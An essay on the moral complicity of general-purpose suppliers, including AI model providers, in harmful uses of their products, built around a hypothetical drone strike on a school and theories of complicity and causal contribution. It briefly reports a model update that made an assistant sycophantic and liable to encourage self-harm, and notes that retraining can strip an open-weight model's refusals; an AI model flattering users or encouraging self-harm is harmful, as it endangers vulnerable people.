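# The moral responsibility of general-purpose suppliers for harmful operations

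## Suppliers, wrongdoers and the question of shared blame

When a buyer uses an ordinary product to do serious wrong, how much of the moral blame, if any, belongs to the company that sold it? The question arises for microcontrollers, industrial chemicals, cloud storage and AI models. A general-purpose supplier sells a product that has many uses and was not designed for the harmful one. Criminal lawyers call the person or organization that carries out the main wrong the principal. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits.

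A driver who waits outside a bank for the robbers is clearly complicit, because the driver knows the plan, wants it to succeed and has come for no other reason. It is much harder to judge whether the dealer who sold the robbers their car is complicit.

The biggest obstacle to blaming the dealer is that the robbers chose freely. In Anglo-American law, an earlier actor escapes liability for a harm when a later actor causes it deliberately, without coercion, while of sound mind and for motives the earlier actor did not supply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law*). Lawyers say that the later act breaks the causal chain. But under a common-law maxim, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Criminal law also separately imposes secondary liability on those who aid or encourage a principal. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023)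 gives the mental element of secondary liability as an intention to encourage or assist, whereas the dealer apparently intended only to sell a car.

General-purpose products also have good uses, which would suffer if suppliers withdrew them. A chipmaker that stopped selling its chips, for example, would hurt hospitals long before it hindered an army. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) reports a general aversion to holding the creators of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harms when the systems have substantial lawful uses.

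None of this settles the matter in the supplier's favour. The dealer took the money, may have heard what the car was for, and could perhaps have easily kept the keys. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that people can be involved in someone else's wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others. They add that a complicit contribution, though wrong in itself, can still be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

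### Four things that "responsible" can mean

People who argue about suppliers often mean different things by "responsible". In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's different senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible for it. Courts held him responsible in both criminal and civil proceedings, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted such uses into role, cause, liability and mental capacity. A slightly different division is more useful for suppliers: causing the harm, deserving blame for it, being legally liable for it, and owing repair. The duties of a role still matter, because blame and liability often depend on what the supplier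 had a duty to do.

Porter and colleagues set a low bar for causing a harm, requiring only that an actor was *a* cause. They suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a drone strike needs an order, an armed aircraft, a working flight controller and a set of coordinates, and that these together are enough. Without the chip in the flight controller, they would not be enough, so the sale of the chip counts as a cause. The sale of the aircraft's fuel counts for the same reason. Courts more often use the but-for test, under which the defendant's act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The two tests can give different results when another seller was ready to supply the same chip.

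Blame requires more than causation. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes an accident but may have done nothing blameworthy. For Porter and colleagues, an outcome is morally attributable to an actor only if the actor was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of the care it owed to others. The foresight condition includes constructive knowledge, which is what a supplier should have known, whether or not it did. On the prevailing philosophical view, companies can meet all these conditions, but according to Porter and colleagues, AI systems cannot, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. On that view, a language model that helps with an attack bears none of the blame, and questions of blame for its output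 concern the people and institutions that built, sold and used it.

Legal liability has its own rules. A criminal conviction normally requires prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. Strict liability does not require fault, so a company may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even though, in Johnson's example, it did everything possible to make the product safe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. But a rule about defects rarely applies to a component that worked as its maker promised, and components usually do work when a weapon hits what its user aimed at. A trader who suspects what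 a customer is planning and sells anyway may deserve blame even if there is too little proof for any court to hold the trader liable.

Arguments about suppliers most often leave out responsibility in the sense of a duty to repair harm. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) sort responses to harms from AI supply chains into the four kinds named in their title, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. A duty to repair need not depend on guilt. A driver who has a heart attack and hits someone did nothing wrong, yet most people would expect her to ask after the person she hit, and her insurer to pay. A supplier might likewise owe money to victims, or its sales records to investigators, because its product played a part or because it profited. People disagree about whether profit alone can create such a duty.

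### What the suppliers sell

A component is of little use until someone builds it into something else, and a general-purpose component can be built into many different things. The same model of microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, can read sensors and switch motors in washing machines, insulin pumps and drones. AI models are components too. Under *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. The Act also distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and sales material, from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of a general-purpose product can honestly state a purpose so wide that it excludes almost nothing, and most of the argument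 is then about what the maker could foresee. AI models differ from most hardware in that customers who adapt a model by further training change the product itself, a point that *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* stresses.

Dual-use is a term from export control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Read literally, that covers nearly every microcontroller in the world. The duty to obtain a licence is narrower and applies mainly to listed items, in categories that include electronics, computers, lasers and navigation equipment. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, unlisted items also need a licence if they are intended for certain uses, such as chemical weapons. Much therefore depends on a product's end use and end user.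 Dual-use is also different from general-purpose. A solvent with one industrial use and one use in making a chemical weapon is dual-use but not general-purpose.

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. It is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. What the supplier can do after the sale depends on where that file is kept. A customer of a hosted model never receives the file. The customer sends text through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call on another), and computers controlled by the supplier or its partner run the model and return the answer. Because every use runs on those computers, the supplier can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules and patch or withdraw the model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model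 Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains. OpenAI, for example, went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update left the model excessively sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm. A hosted model can also decline a single request (a refusal), which is different from the supplier closing the customer's account.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the company's two open models fits on a single high-end graphics chip, and the smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI concedes in the same document that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The file includes the model's trained tendency to refuse,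 but Casper and colleagues point out that further training can undo it and that users can trivially disable any separate filter. Websites that host the file can take it down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but nobody can recall the copies already made.

Like an open-weight model, an ordinary chip keeps working without its maker. But a chipmaker can stop supplying a customer with new chips, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent further copying. A chip also carries out any instructions it receives and has no equivalent of a model's ability to refuse.

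### An invented strike

The facts of the real strikes of 2026 are open to dispute, so this section uses a hypothetical case. An armed force is fighting a militia in a border district. Its intelligence unit has gathered several thousand intercepted messages and observers' notes, and stores them on servers rented from a cloud company. An analyst sends a batch of them to a hosted language model and asks which buildings the militia uses and who else is inside. The first building in the model's summary is a school. According to the summary, two militia officers slept there until Tuesday but have left, and about forty families have since moved in.

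The commander reads the summary on Thursday, understands it, and orders a drone strike on the school to frighten the district into giving the officers up. The strike kills thirty-one people. A deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime, and the commander, who acted under no threat, is plainly the principal. Every product worked. The microcontroller kept the drone steady, the servers returned the right files, and the summary was accurate. Three companies are general-purpose suppliers. The firm that built the drone is not one of them, because it sold the drone as a weapon.

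| Supplier | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller maker | It sells hundreds of millions of identical chips a year through distributors. It had seen press reports of its chips in military drones. It had never heard of this drone's builder, which bought from a reseller. | Before the sale, it could have pressed its distributors to ask about end use and end user. After the sale, it could do nothing that would have reached this chip. |
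| Cloud company | It rents storage directly to the defence ministry and knew which unit held the account and how fast its storage was growing. It never opened the files. Eight months before the strike, a newspaper reported that the unit used the service to choose targets, some of them unlawful. | It could have questioned the ministry, reviewed its own records or disabled the unit's services at any time in those eight months. The force could have moved its data to another host within weeks. |
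| Language-model supplier | It knew that the ministry was its customer, under terms that forbid use for unlawful violence. The full request passed through its computers. An automated monitor scanned the text and raised no alarm, and no employee read it. | It could have trained the model to refuse such requests, set the monitor to be more sensitive, or closed the account. The model could have declined this request before it produced the summary. |

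The cloud company's position has a real precedent. In May 2025 Microsoft described its relationship with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial one, subject to the same acceptable use policy as any other customer's (Microsoft, 2025). Four months later, after an article in The Guardian prompted a review, the company's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that the review relied on Microsoft's own business records and that the company had never accessed the customer's content.

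The three companies differ in how much they know, for a reason that applies well beyond armed forces. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for how little a company can see of a supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. The chipmaker can see only as far as its distributors. The cloud company can see the ministry's account, but not the contents of its files. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand the use best and that no single party controls the whole chain. It concludes that a regulator who put the whole burden on one party would make that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

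The last row of the table would be completely different if the analyst had run an open-weight model on the force's own machines. The model could have produced an identical summary, but its developer would not have known who the customer was or what they requested. The developer's last chance to act would have been before it published the model.

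## When a supplier counts as complicit

Whether the microcontroller maker and the model supplier were complicit in the strike on the school depends on what complicity is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think an accomplice has to take part in the wrongdoing, while others think helping to bring it about is enough. General-purpose suppliers usually help without taking part, so in most cases whether they are complicit depends on which view is right.

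### Joining in

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in the book *Complicity* (2000), argued that people become complicit by taking part in a group's wrongdoing. In one of Kutz's main examples, the Allied firebombing of Dresden, so many bombers took part that no single crew made a difference to the result. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, none of the airmen would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz therefore proposed a Complicity Principle, under which someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the whole group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Lawson (2011) quotes and then amends this principle in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an airman's responsibilities under the principle include regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace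 with post-war Germany.

To participate in a collective act, a person needs what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do their part of the act in pursuit of a shared goal. If one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine, each has done only their own shopping, but the picnic is the work of both. Participants need not want the goal. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) describes an airman who takes part in the bombing even though he strongly opposes it and flies only under threat of a dishonourable discharge.

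The microcontroller maker had no participatory intention, because it aimed to sell chips and would have done just as well if none of them had gone into a drone. The model supplier is a slightly harder case, because it agreed to help the ministry's staff work through their documents. Kutz discusses an engineer at a company that sells land mines to countries at war. The engineer intends to produce control modules but need not intend the sale of mines, let alone the civilian casualties. Kutz still holds the engineer accountable, though less so than the vice-president for sales, who has to promote the mines' destructiveness or reliability. The model supplier's staff might likewise have intended to help the ministry read its files without intending to help it attack a school.

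But the engineer's case differs from a sale between two organizations with separate aims, because the engineer works inside a company whose product has one use. Katz argues that a shopper who buys a dress wants the dress and does not thereby join the retailer's project of sourcing and selling clothes. The same is true of the seller, who wants the money and usually has no interest in what the buyer does next.

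On Kutz's view, most general-purpose suppliers are not complicit. The exceptions are those who take up the customer's project, for example by sending engineers to help an intelligence unit choose civilian targets. In *Problematic Accountability* (2010), the online version of a chapter of the book, Kutz accepts that the principle does not ordinarily cover people whose separate emissions add up to serious damage, because they are not deliberately taking part in anything together. A defender of Kutz could add that a supplier who is not complicit may still be to blame for carelessness.

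That reply is less convincing when the seller knows that the buyer intends harm. Katz imagines Bahani, who works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a customer who is plainly about to go on a stabbing spree. Bahani strongly opposes the plan and has no part in it. Read strictly, Kutz's principle does not make Bahani an accomplice, but calling the sale merely careless seems far too mild.

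Lawson's amendment deals with such cases by requiring knowing contribution instead of intentional participation. Lawson's example is motorists, whose emissions together do great harm. They share no goal, but each can recognize that they are adding to that harm, and Lawson thinks this is enough to make them accountable.

The microcontroller maker knew from the press that its chips were in military drones. Armies also use drones lawfully, so it did not yet know of a wrong, but a few well-documented reports of attacks on civilians would give it that knowledge. The model supplier's computers processed the whole request, but no employee read it, so in the ordinary sense the company did not know what the analyst had asked. A supplier can therefore avoid complicity by not looking at how its product is used, unless people are also responsible for what they ought to know. Lawson sees merit in that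 idea but leaves it aside because it raises hard questions about how much people must find out about the effects of their conduct.

Lawson's principle seems to blame too many people, and to blame them all equally for the whole harm. Lawson replies that blame varies with how far a person's role commits them to treating the harmful goal as worthwhile. The vice-president of the mine company cannot do her job without pursuing the sale of mines, but a shipping clerk can, even one who works twelve-hour shifts and so appears to contribute more to causing the harm. How much each person contributes matters only after the kind of role has been settled. Lawson adds that a clerk with a family and few other job prospects would almost certainly be justified in staying. By this measure both suppliers would be among the least blameworthy, since neither company's success depended on anyone attacking a school.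 Lawson counts many more suppliers as complicit than Kutz does, but blames most of them very little.

### Helping to bring it about

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that nobody can take part in a wrong without affecting it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and accomplices make theirs through principals. The commander killed the people in the school. The suppliers did not, because on Gardner's definition nobody kills by contributing to a killing that someone else carries out, but they may still have been complicit. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit even if the burglar could have broken in without them. But a failed attempt to help does not count as complicity, just as a failed attempt at murder does not count as murder.

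Both suppliers contributed in this sense, as did the companies that sold the fuel and supplied electricity to the servers. If causal contribution were enough for complicity, nearly every business that deals with an army would be complicit in the army's crimes, and a large chipmaker would be complicit in a vast number of crimes every year.

Gardner does not accept that result. Showing that someone contributed to a wrong leaves open what they intended and knew. A contributor also has something to justify, and Gardner would consider the justification before calling anyone an accomplice. Gardner also thinks that people should usually give more attention to their own conduct than to other people's, because they can control it better. How well they can prevent someone else's wrong depends partly on their relationship to the wrongdoer and on how much they know. These two factors distinguish the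 two suppliers better than causation does. The chipmaker had never heard of the drone's builder, whereas the model supplier had a contract with the ministry and the analyst's request on its own computers.

Gardner also insists that it is up to each person to justify or excuse their own acts. Blomberg replies that it may be up to someone else to justify them as well, and that one person can be fully, though not solely, blameworthy for another's free act. If so, the commander can be fully blameworthy without making a supplier any less so.

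*Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) answers Gardner by arguing that an accomplice's act must be of a kind that could contribute to the crime, but need not actually do so. Larkin, a New Zealander, overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and, without telling them, went to stand watch. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz supposes instead that Larkin had come in time but that another lookout had shouted the warning first. Larkin's watch would then have had no effect on the burglary, yet Kutz thinks he would have been an accomplice. In an Alabama case of 1894, a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law meant to kill. The court held that it was enough to have deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that the victim would have taken it. The common element in these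 cases is the accomplice's state of mind, which is directed at the principal's act as well as the accomplice's own.

Suppose the commander had already chosen the school and never opened the model's summary. On Gardner's view, the model supplier would not have been complicit, because it would not have helped. On Kutz's view, it could have been complicit, but only if it had meant to assist the attack. An ordinary supplier has no such aim, so it would not be complicit on either view. The disagreement matters more for people like Tally, who try hard to help and may not succeed.

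Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues in the handbook chapter *Complicity* that most complicity is just causation. In one example, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60 percent chance the friend will do it. In another, he builds a machine that has a 60 percent chance of killing the enemy. The enemy dies in both cases. Bazargan-Forward holds that the man is liable on the same basis in each, because he culpably caused a death, and that the friend's free choice doesn't change that basis. Bazargan-Forward finds the opposing view, that free actions have no causes, metaphysically untenable.

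The word "culpably" excludes many suppliers from this view, though it might seem harsher on them than Gardner's. Bazargan-Forward also allows that a contributor may act less wrongly when the contribution is less likely to lead to a wrong. Any one of several hundred million microcontrollers is extremely unlikely to guide an unlawful strike. The analyst's request carried a much higher risk because it came from an army at war and concerned buildings the army might attack. Even so, a careful commander trying to spare civilians would also have asked who was inside.

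Bazargan-Forward thinks people can sometimes be complicit in a harm without helping to cause it. Suppose a villain asks the local criminals for money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of them send far more than the job costs. Any one donation might go unspent. The donor is still liable, in Bazargan-Forward's view, because the villain promised to hire a killer in return for the money and so acts as the donor's agent. This agency is stronger when the agreement is more formal or the stakes are higher. It hardly ever applies to suppliers. The ministry did not promise anyone a strike in return for chips or summaries, and it acted on its own behalf.

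### A low threshold and a graded scale

Lepora and Goodin require both a causal contribution and a degree of knowledge. As Katz summarizes their account, a complicit act must contribute causally to someone else's wrongdoing and cannot be involuntary or accidental. The person must also have believed, or had reason to believe, that the other was doing or planning wrong and that the act would contribute to it. In a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin say that a potential contribution is enough, which brings them closer to Kutz than to Gardner on help that turns out not to matter. But they do not require a shared purpose or a joint action, and they say people can be complicit without in any sense "joining" the wrongdoer.

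*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, distinguishes complicity from four ways of being close to a wrongdoer without contributing to the wrong: tacitly assenting to it, forgiving it, associating socially with the wrongdoer, and being nearby. An executive who dined with the defence minister after the strike might deserve criticism, but the dinner would not make the executive complicit in the strike. Any of the four can become complicity if it encourages further wrongs, as when criminals offend again because they know that a witness will not report them.

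People who plan or carry out a wrong together are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. In the summary's examples, a researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm contributes to harms that others do with it, while consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A general-purpose supplier can therefore become a co-principal by tailoring its product to a wrongful plan.

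The hardest part of the threshold to apply is what a supplier should have known. Lepora and Goodin limit this to things that the supplier could have discovered and that were worth the time and effort to discover. The microcontroller maker was not complicit in this strike if it could not have found out about the drone's builder through any inquiry, but it may have been if its distributors could have found out by asking the reseller a few questions. The request on the model supplier's computers did not by itself reveal the commander's plan, but a newspaper had reported months earlier that the unit was choosing unlawful targets. A supplier that knew its customer was the defence ministry could reasonably be expected to have read that report and asked about it, so the model supplier probably crosses the threshold.

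Crossing it means only that a supplier has a case to answer. The amount of blame depends on four variables.

| Variable | Microcontroller maker | Language-model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the principal wrong | A deliberate attack that killed thirty-one people | The same |
| Responsibility for the contributory act | The sale was voluntary, but the company could have learned little about the buyer | The service was voluntary, and the company held the request and could have learned of the unit's record |
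| Extent of contribution | The drone needed a controller, but many people made choices between the sale and the strike | The summary told the commander who was in the school, shortly before the order |
| Shared purpose with the wrongdoer | None | None |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function as a formula, which in words is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

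Responsibility depends on three things: whether the person acted voluntarily, whether they knew or should have known that their act would contribute, and whether they knew or should have known that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these is missing, the person bears no responsibility and therefore no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

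Neither supplier shared the commander's purpose, so the second half of the formula is zero for both. The badness of the strike is also the same for both, so their blame differs only because of responsibility and contribution, which are multiplied together. To use invented scores, if the chipmaker scored 0.1 on both factors and the model supplier scored 0.5 on both, the chipmaker would bear a hundredth of the blame of a fully responsible and essential contributor, and the model supplier a quarter. Nobody has a way to measure such scores, and a review of Lepora and Goodin's book in *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework "a bit clunky", though useful. Oddly, the second half of the formula leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a war criminal's. This does not affect ordinary suppliers, who share neither purpose.

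In the formula, "badness" means how bad the wrong is, not how bad the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin give the example of Sam, who forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim did the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. By the same reasoning, a supplier could not reduce its own blame by showing that the commander acted under threat.

Katz objects that multiplying blame by contribution makes a very small contribution to even a terrible wrong almost blameless. In the main example, a shopper knowingly buys a dress made by enslaved children from a retailer so large that one purchase changes nothing. Katz accepts that the contribution is tiny, but argues that the purchase can still compromise the shopper's integrity and express disregard for the children. Katz considers this an offence against them rather than a clear moral wrong. The criticism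 applies to a supplier that keeps selling after learning how some customers use its products. But while the shopper makes one purchase out of a million, a chipmaker makes all of its own sales and sets the policy for them, so it cannot treat its contribution as that of a single chip.

### Wrong in itself but right overall

Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, was teaching a medical session in a poor, war-torn country when a young soldier asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer might have protected his victims from infection and unwanted pregnancy, but she wondered whether it had also made her complicit in any rapes he later committed.

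Lepora and Goodin allow that an act can be wrong in one respect and still be the best thing to do. Philosophers call such an act wrong *pro tanto* ("to that extent") but not wrong all things considered. The review mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin prefer this description to saying that someone with pure intentions does nothing wrong. If the contribution remains a wrong, the contributor has a reason to keep it as small as possible and to stop when it no longer serves the greater good. Gardner would consider at least some justifications before deciding whether someone is an accomplice, so a person with a good enough reason might never count as one. The two approaches can lead to the same conclusion about what a supplier should do but differ on whether it still has something to regret.

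Small contributions are easier to justify. In one version of Katz's example, the shopper is a low-income parent, and a dress made by well-treated workers costs three times as much. Katz thinks buying the cheaper dress may not be wrong overall. A shopper who could comfortably pay the difference has a weaker excuse.

A product's good uses justify a supplier's contribution to wrongdoing only if the supplier could not have provided those benefits without it. A chipmaker cannot make a microcontroller that works in insulin pumps but not in drones, so it has to accept that some of its chips will end up in weapons. It can, however, refuse to sell through distributors who never ask who is buying.

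The model supplier cannot rely on the same argument, because declining the analyst's request would not have stopped the model from helping anyone else. The supplier would have to argue that answering this kind of question does good in itself, since an army that knows who is in a building can avoid killing them. This is a serious argument, but it is much weaker when the customer is a unit already reported to choose unlawful targets.

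## How much a supplier contributes, and whether being replaceable matters

Lepora and Goodin multiply a supplier's blame by the extent of its contribution, which helps only if people can compare contributions. Philosophers of war have argued a great deal about how much different people contribute, because some think the extent of a person's contribution decides whether that person may be killed. They ask whether people who supply guns or food to an army fighting an unjust war contribute enough to lose their protection from attack.

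On the traditional view, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers whichever side is in the right, and nobody may deliberately attack civilians. Jeff McMahan and other revisionists reject this, holding that people lose their right not to be killed in war in the same way as in ordinary life, by being responsible for an unjust threat to someone else. Philosophers call such people liable to attack. On this view, a soldier who defends a country against invasion is not liable, but a civilian who helps the invaders may be.

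### Guns, food and small parts

Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, discusses workers who provide an army with things it could not fight without, including weapons and transport but also food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care. Fabre argues that a worker's liability to attack depends on how far that worker is causally and morally responsible for the unjust threat, and that the worker's own contribution must reach a threshold. Fabre rejects the common view that arms workers are liable while cooks and doctors are not because only arms workers make a distinctively military contribution.

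Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, quote Fabre's examples. Tightening screws on a tank engine and designing a tiny piece of equipment for a gun fall below the threshold for liability. Driving a truckload of munitions to an armoury division or taking charge of the sales contracts between a factory and the army might reach it. By these examples, the engineer who designed the microcontroller in the drone is not liable, but the manager who negotiated the language-model supplier's contract with the ministry might be. The threshold applies to individual workers, though. A company does everything that its designers, salespeople and drivers do, so it can contribute a good deal even if no single employee does.

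McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, lists degree of causal contribution as one of six things that affect liability. The others include whether the person could foresee the harm, what excuses they have, and whether someone else is more responsible. McMahan thinks that most civilians contribute a negligible amount. A single vote almost never changes an election, and only a small part of one person's taxes goes to the war. Taxes also pay for many good things, so people are justified in paying them. And if strengthening a country's economy made people liable, a vast number of foreigners who trade with it would be liable too. A maker of general-purpose goods could argue much the same about its sales, though those sales are not always small.

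Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues that many soldiers contribute no more than civilians. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and only sixty to eighty aircraft, so most of the crew never attack anyone. If their small and individually unnecessary contributions make them liable, then civilians who supply military necessities should be liable too, and so should a maths teacher whose pupil becomes a gunner. If such contributions are too small to make someone liable, many soldiers are not liable either. McMahan replies that much of a carrier's support crew makes an immediate and necessary contribution, because the planes could not fly without it.

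In one of Lazar's examples, a man who blames his former boss for his dismissal legally buys a gun and attacks him. The gunsmith who sold it had no idea of the plan and is blameless. But on McMahan's theory, as Lazar interprets it, the gunsmith is still minimally responsible for the attack because he freely chose to sell a product that people sometimes misuse. Lazar points out the awkward implication that the theory would permit the boss to use the gunsmith as a human shield if that were the boss's only way to survive.

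The example also shows that liability to attack is different from blame. McMahan explains that liability arises only when someone has to suffer a harm, and that it depends partly on what other people have done and what their options are. What a person deserves depends only on that person's own conduct. A supplier can therefore deserve blame without being liable to attack, or be liable without deserving blame. But both judgments may depend on how much the supplier contributed, so both require some way to measure that contribution.

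### A formula for each cause's share

Beebee and Kaiserman complain that philosophers of war rarely explain what makes a contribution large or small. Without an explanation, it is easy to call a contribution large just because we already think the contributor is liable. Their account begins, much like the NESS test, with a set of events that were together sufficient for the outcome, each of which was needed for the set to be sufficient.

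In their view, causing something does not come in degrees, but contributing to it does. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel *Good Omens* together, and it makes no sense to say that one of them authored it more than the other. One of them may still have had more of the ideas. Similarly, a joint cause contributes more if it came closer to being enough for the outcome by itself. To find its share, Beebee and Kaiserman take the probability of the outcome given that cause and the background conditions. They then divide by the sum of the same probabilities for all the joint causes, including the one they are measuring:

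share of cause 1 = P(outcome | cause 1 and background) ÷ [P(outcome | cause 1 and background) + … + P(outcome | cause *n* and background)]

The shares always add up to 1. Suppose a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a car crash. The driver is so drunk that almost any distraction would have led to a crash, so the probability of a crash given the drunkenness is 0.9. The rain is light and would not have endangered a sober driver, so the probability given the rain is 0.2. The drunkenness therefore contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. If the driver had been slightly drunk and the storm freakishly severe, the storm would have contributed far more.

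The same calculation works for the invented strike on the school. The joint causes are the commander's order, the model's summary and the microcontroller, and everything else is background. Suppose the strike had a probability of 0.8 given the order, 0.3 given the summary and 0.1 given the microcontroller. Now suppose the same three things happened in a district where the force was already bombing buildings every week and a strike on the school was likely anyway.

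| Joint cause | Probability of the strike in the first district | Share | Probability of the strike in the more volatile district | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's order | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Model's summary | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Microcontroller | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.29 |

The microcontroller's share is more than three times as large in the volatile district, although its maker sold the same chip to the same distributor and knew just as little about where it would go. The commander's share falls from two-thirds to well under half, although the order was the same. If the strike had been certain whatever anyone did, all three probabilities would be 1 and each cause would have a share of one-third. These shares would be an absurd measure of blame, since a chipmaker does not become as guilty as a commander just because a war gets worse.

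The shares also depend on what counts as a cause and what counts as background, a distinction that Beebee and Kaiserman admit is difficult to draw. If the drone's fuel were a fourth joint cause in the first district, with a probability of 0.1, the summary's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.23. The model supplier would seem to have contributed less only because the fuel was counted as a cause.

Beebee and Kaiserman doubt that the measure can be used to sort people into groups. They agree with Fabre that it cannot separate military work from welfare work, but they think it cannot separate screw-tighteners from munitions drivers either. If many workers could have tightened a screw on a tank and inspectors checked it several times, the tank would almost certainly have worked without the worker who tightened it, so that worker's share is very small. But the share may be very large if the tank was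 useless until the screw was tightened, only one specialist could have tightened it, and that specialist noticed by chance that it was loose. Similarly, a munitions driver contributes little if dozens of others would have made the trip, but perhaps a lot if nobody else would have.

By the same reasoning, nobody can say in general that selling a chip to an army is a small contribution or that running a model for one is a large contribution. Beebee and Kaiserman also sympathize with the worry that nobody could calculate real shares in the confusion of a war, but say they are offering a theory, not an instruction manual. They take no position on whether the size of a contribution affects liability.

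Whether a supplier contributes to harm can also depend on luck. In *Introduction*, Frowe and Renzo summarize Lars Christie's argument about people who behave identically, though only some end up posing a threat because of factors outside their control. Christie asks what could justify holding only the unlucky ones liable. Similarly, two chipmakers might sell equivalent chips through the same distributor, with one chip going into the drone and the other into a washing machine. Only the first chip contributed to the strike, but its maker behaved no worse than the other company. For companies that sell in such numbers, how they sell is a better guide to blame than where one chip ended up.

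### Whether contributions have sizes at all

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, argues that causation only appears to have degrees, so there is no right measure of how much a cause contributed. Causes can plausibly be ranked in at least two ways, by how close each came to being sufficient for the outcome, as Beebee and Kaiserman propose, or by how close it came to being necessary. These rankings can conflict. In Sartorio's example, a cook makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are the main ingredient, but any other beans would have done. There is much less cilantro, but no other herb would have given the dish its taste. Sartorio thinks both ingredients contributed, but that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

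The invented strike could present the same puzzle. Suppose no other chip would have fitted the drone, and a scout could have told the commander who was in the school. The chip then came closer to being necessary, because the drone could not have flown without it. The summary came closer to being sufficient, because an army is much more likely to strike a building when it has just learned who is inside than when it merely owns a working drone. If Sartorio is right, neither supplier contributed more than the other, and any difference in their blame has to come from something else, such as what they knew or could have done.

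Beebee and Kaiserman reply that closeness to sufficiency and closeness to necessity might both matter morally. There would then sometimes be no answer to who is more responsible, but talk of degrees could still be coherent. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) defends degrees of causation with evidence from psychology. People rate causes by degree in consistent ways, and they distinguish a weak cause from one they are unsure about. If winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. If either would have been enough and both happen, they rate the heads, which was more likely, as more of a cause. Illari and colleagues conclude that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them.

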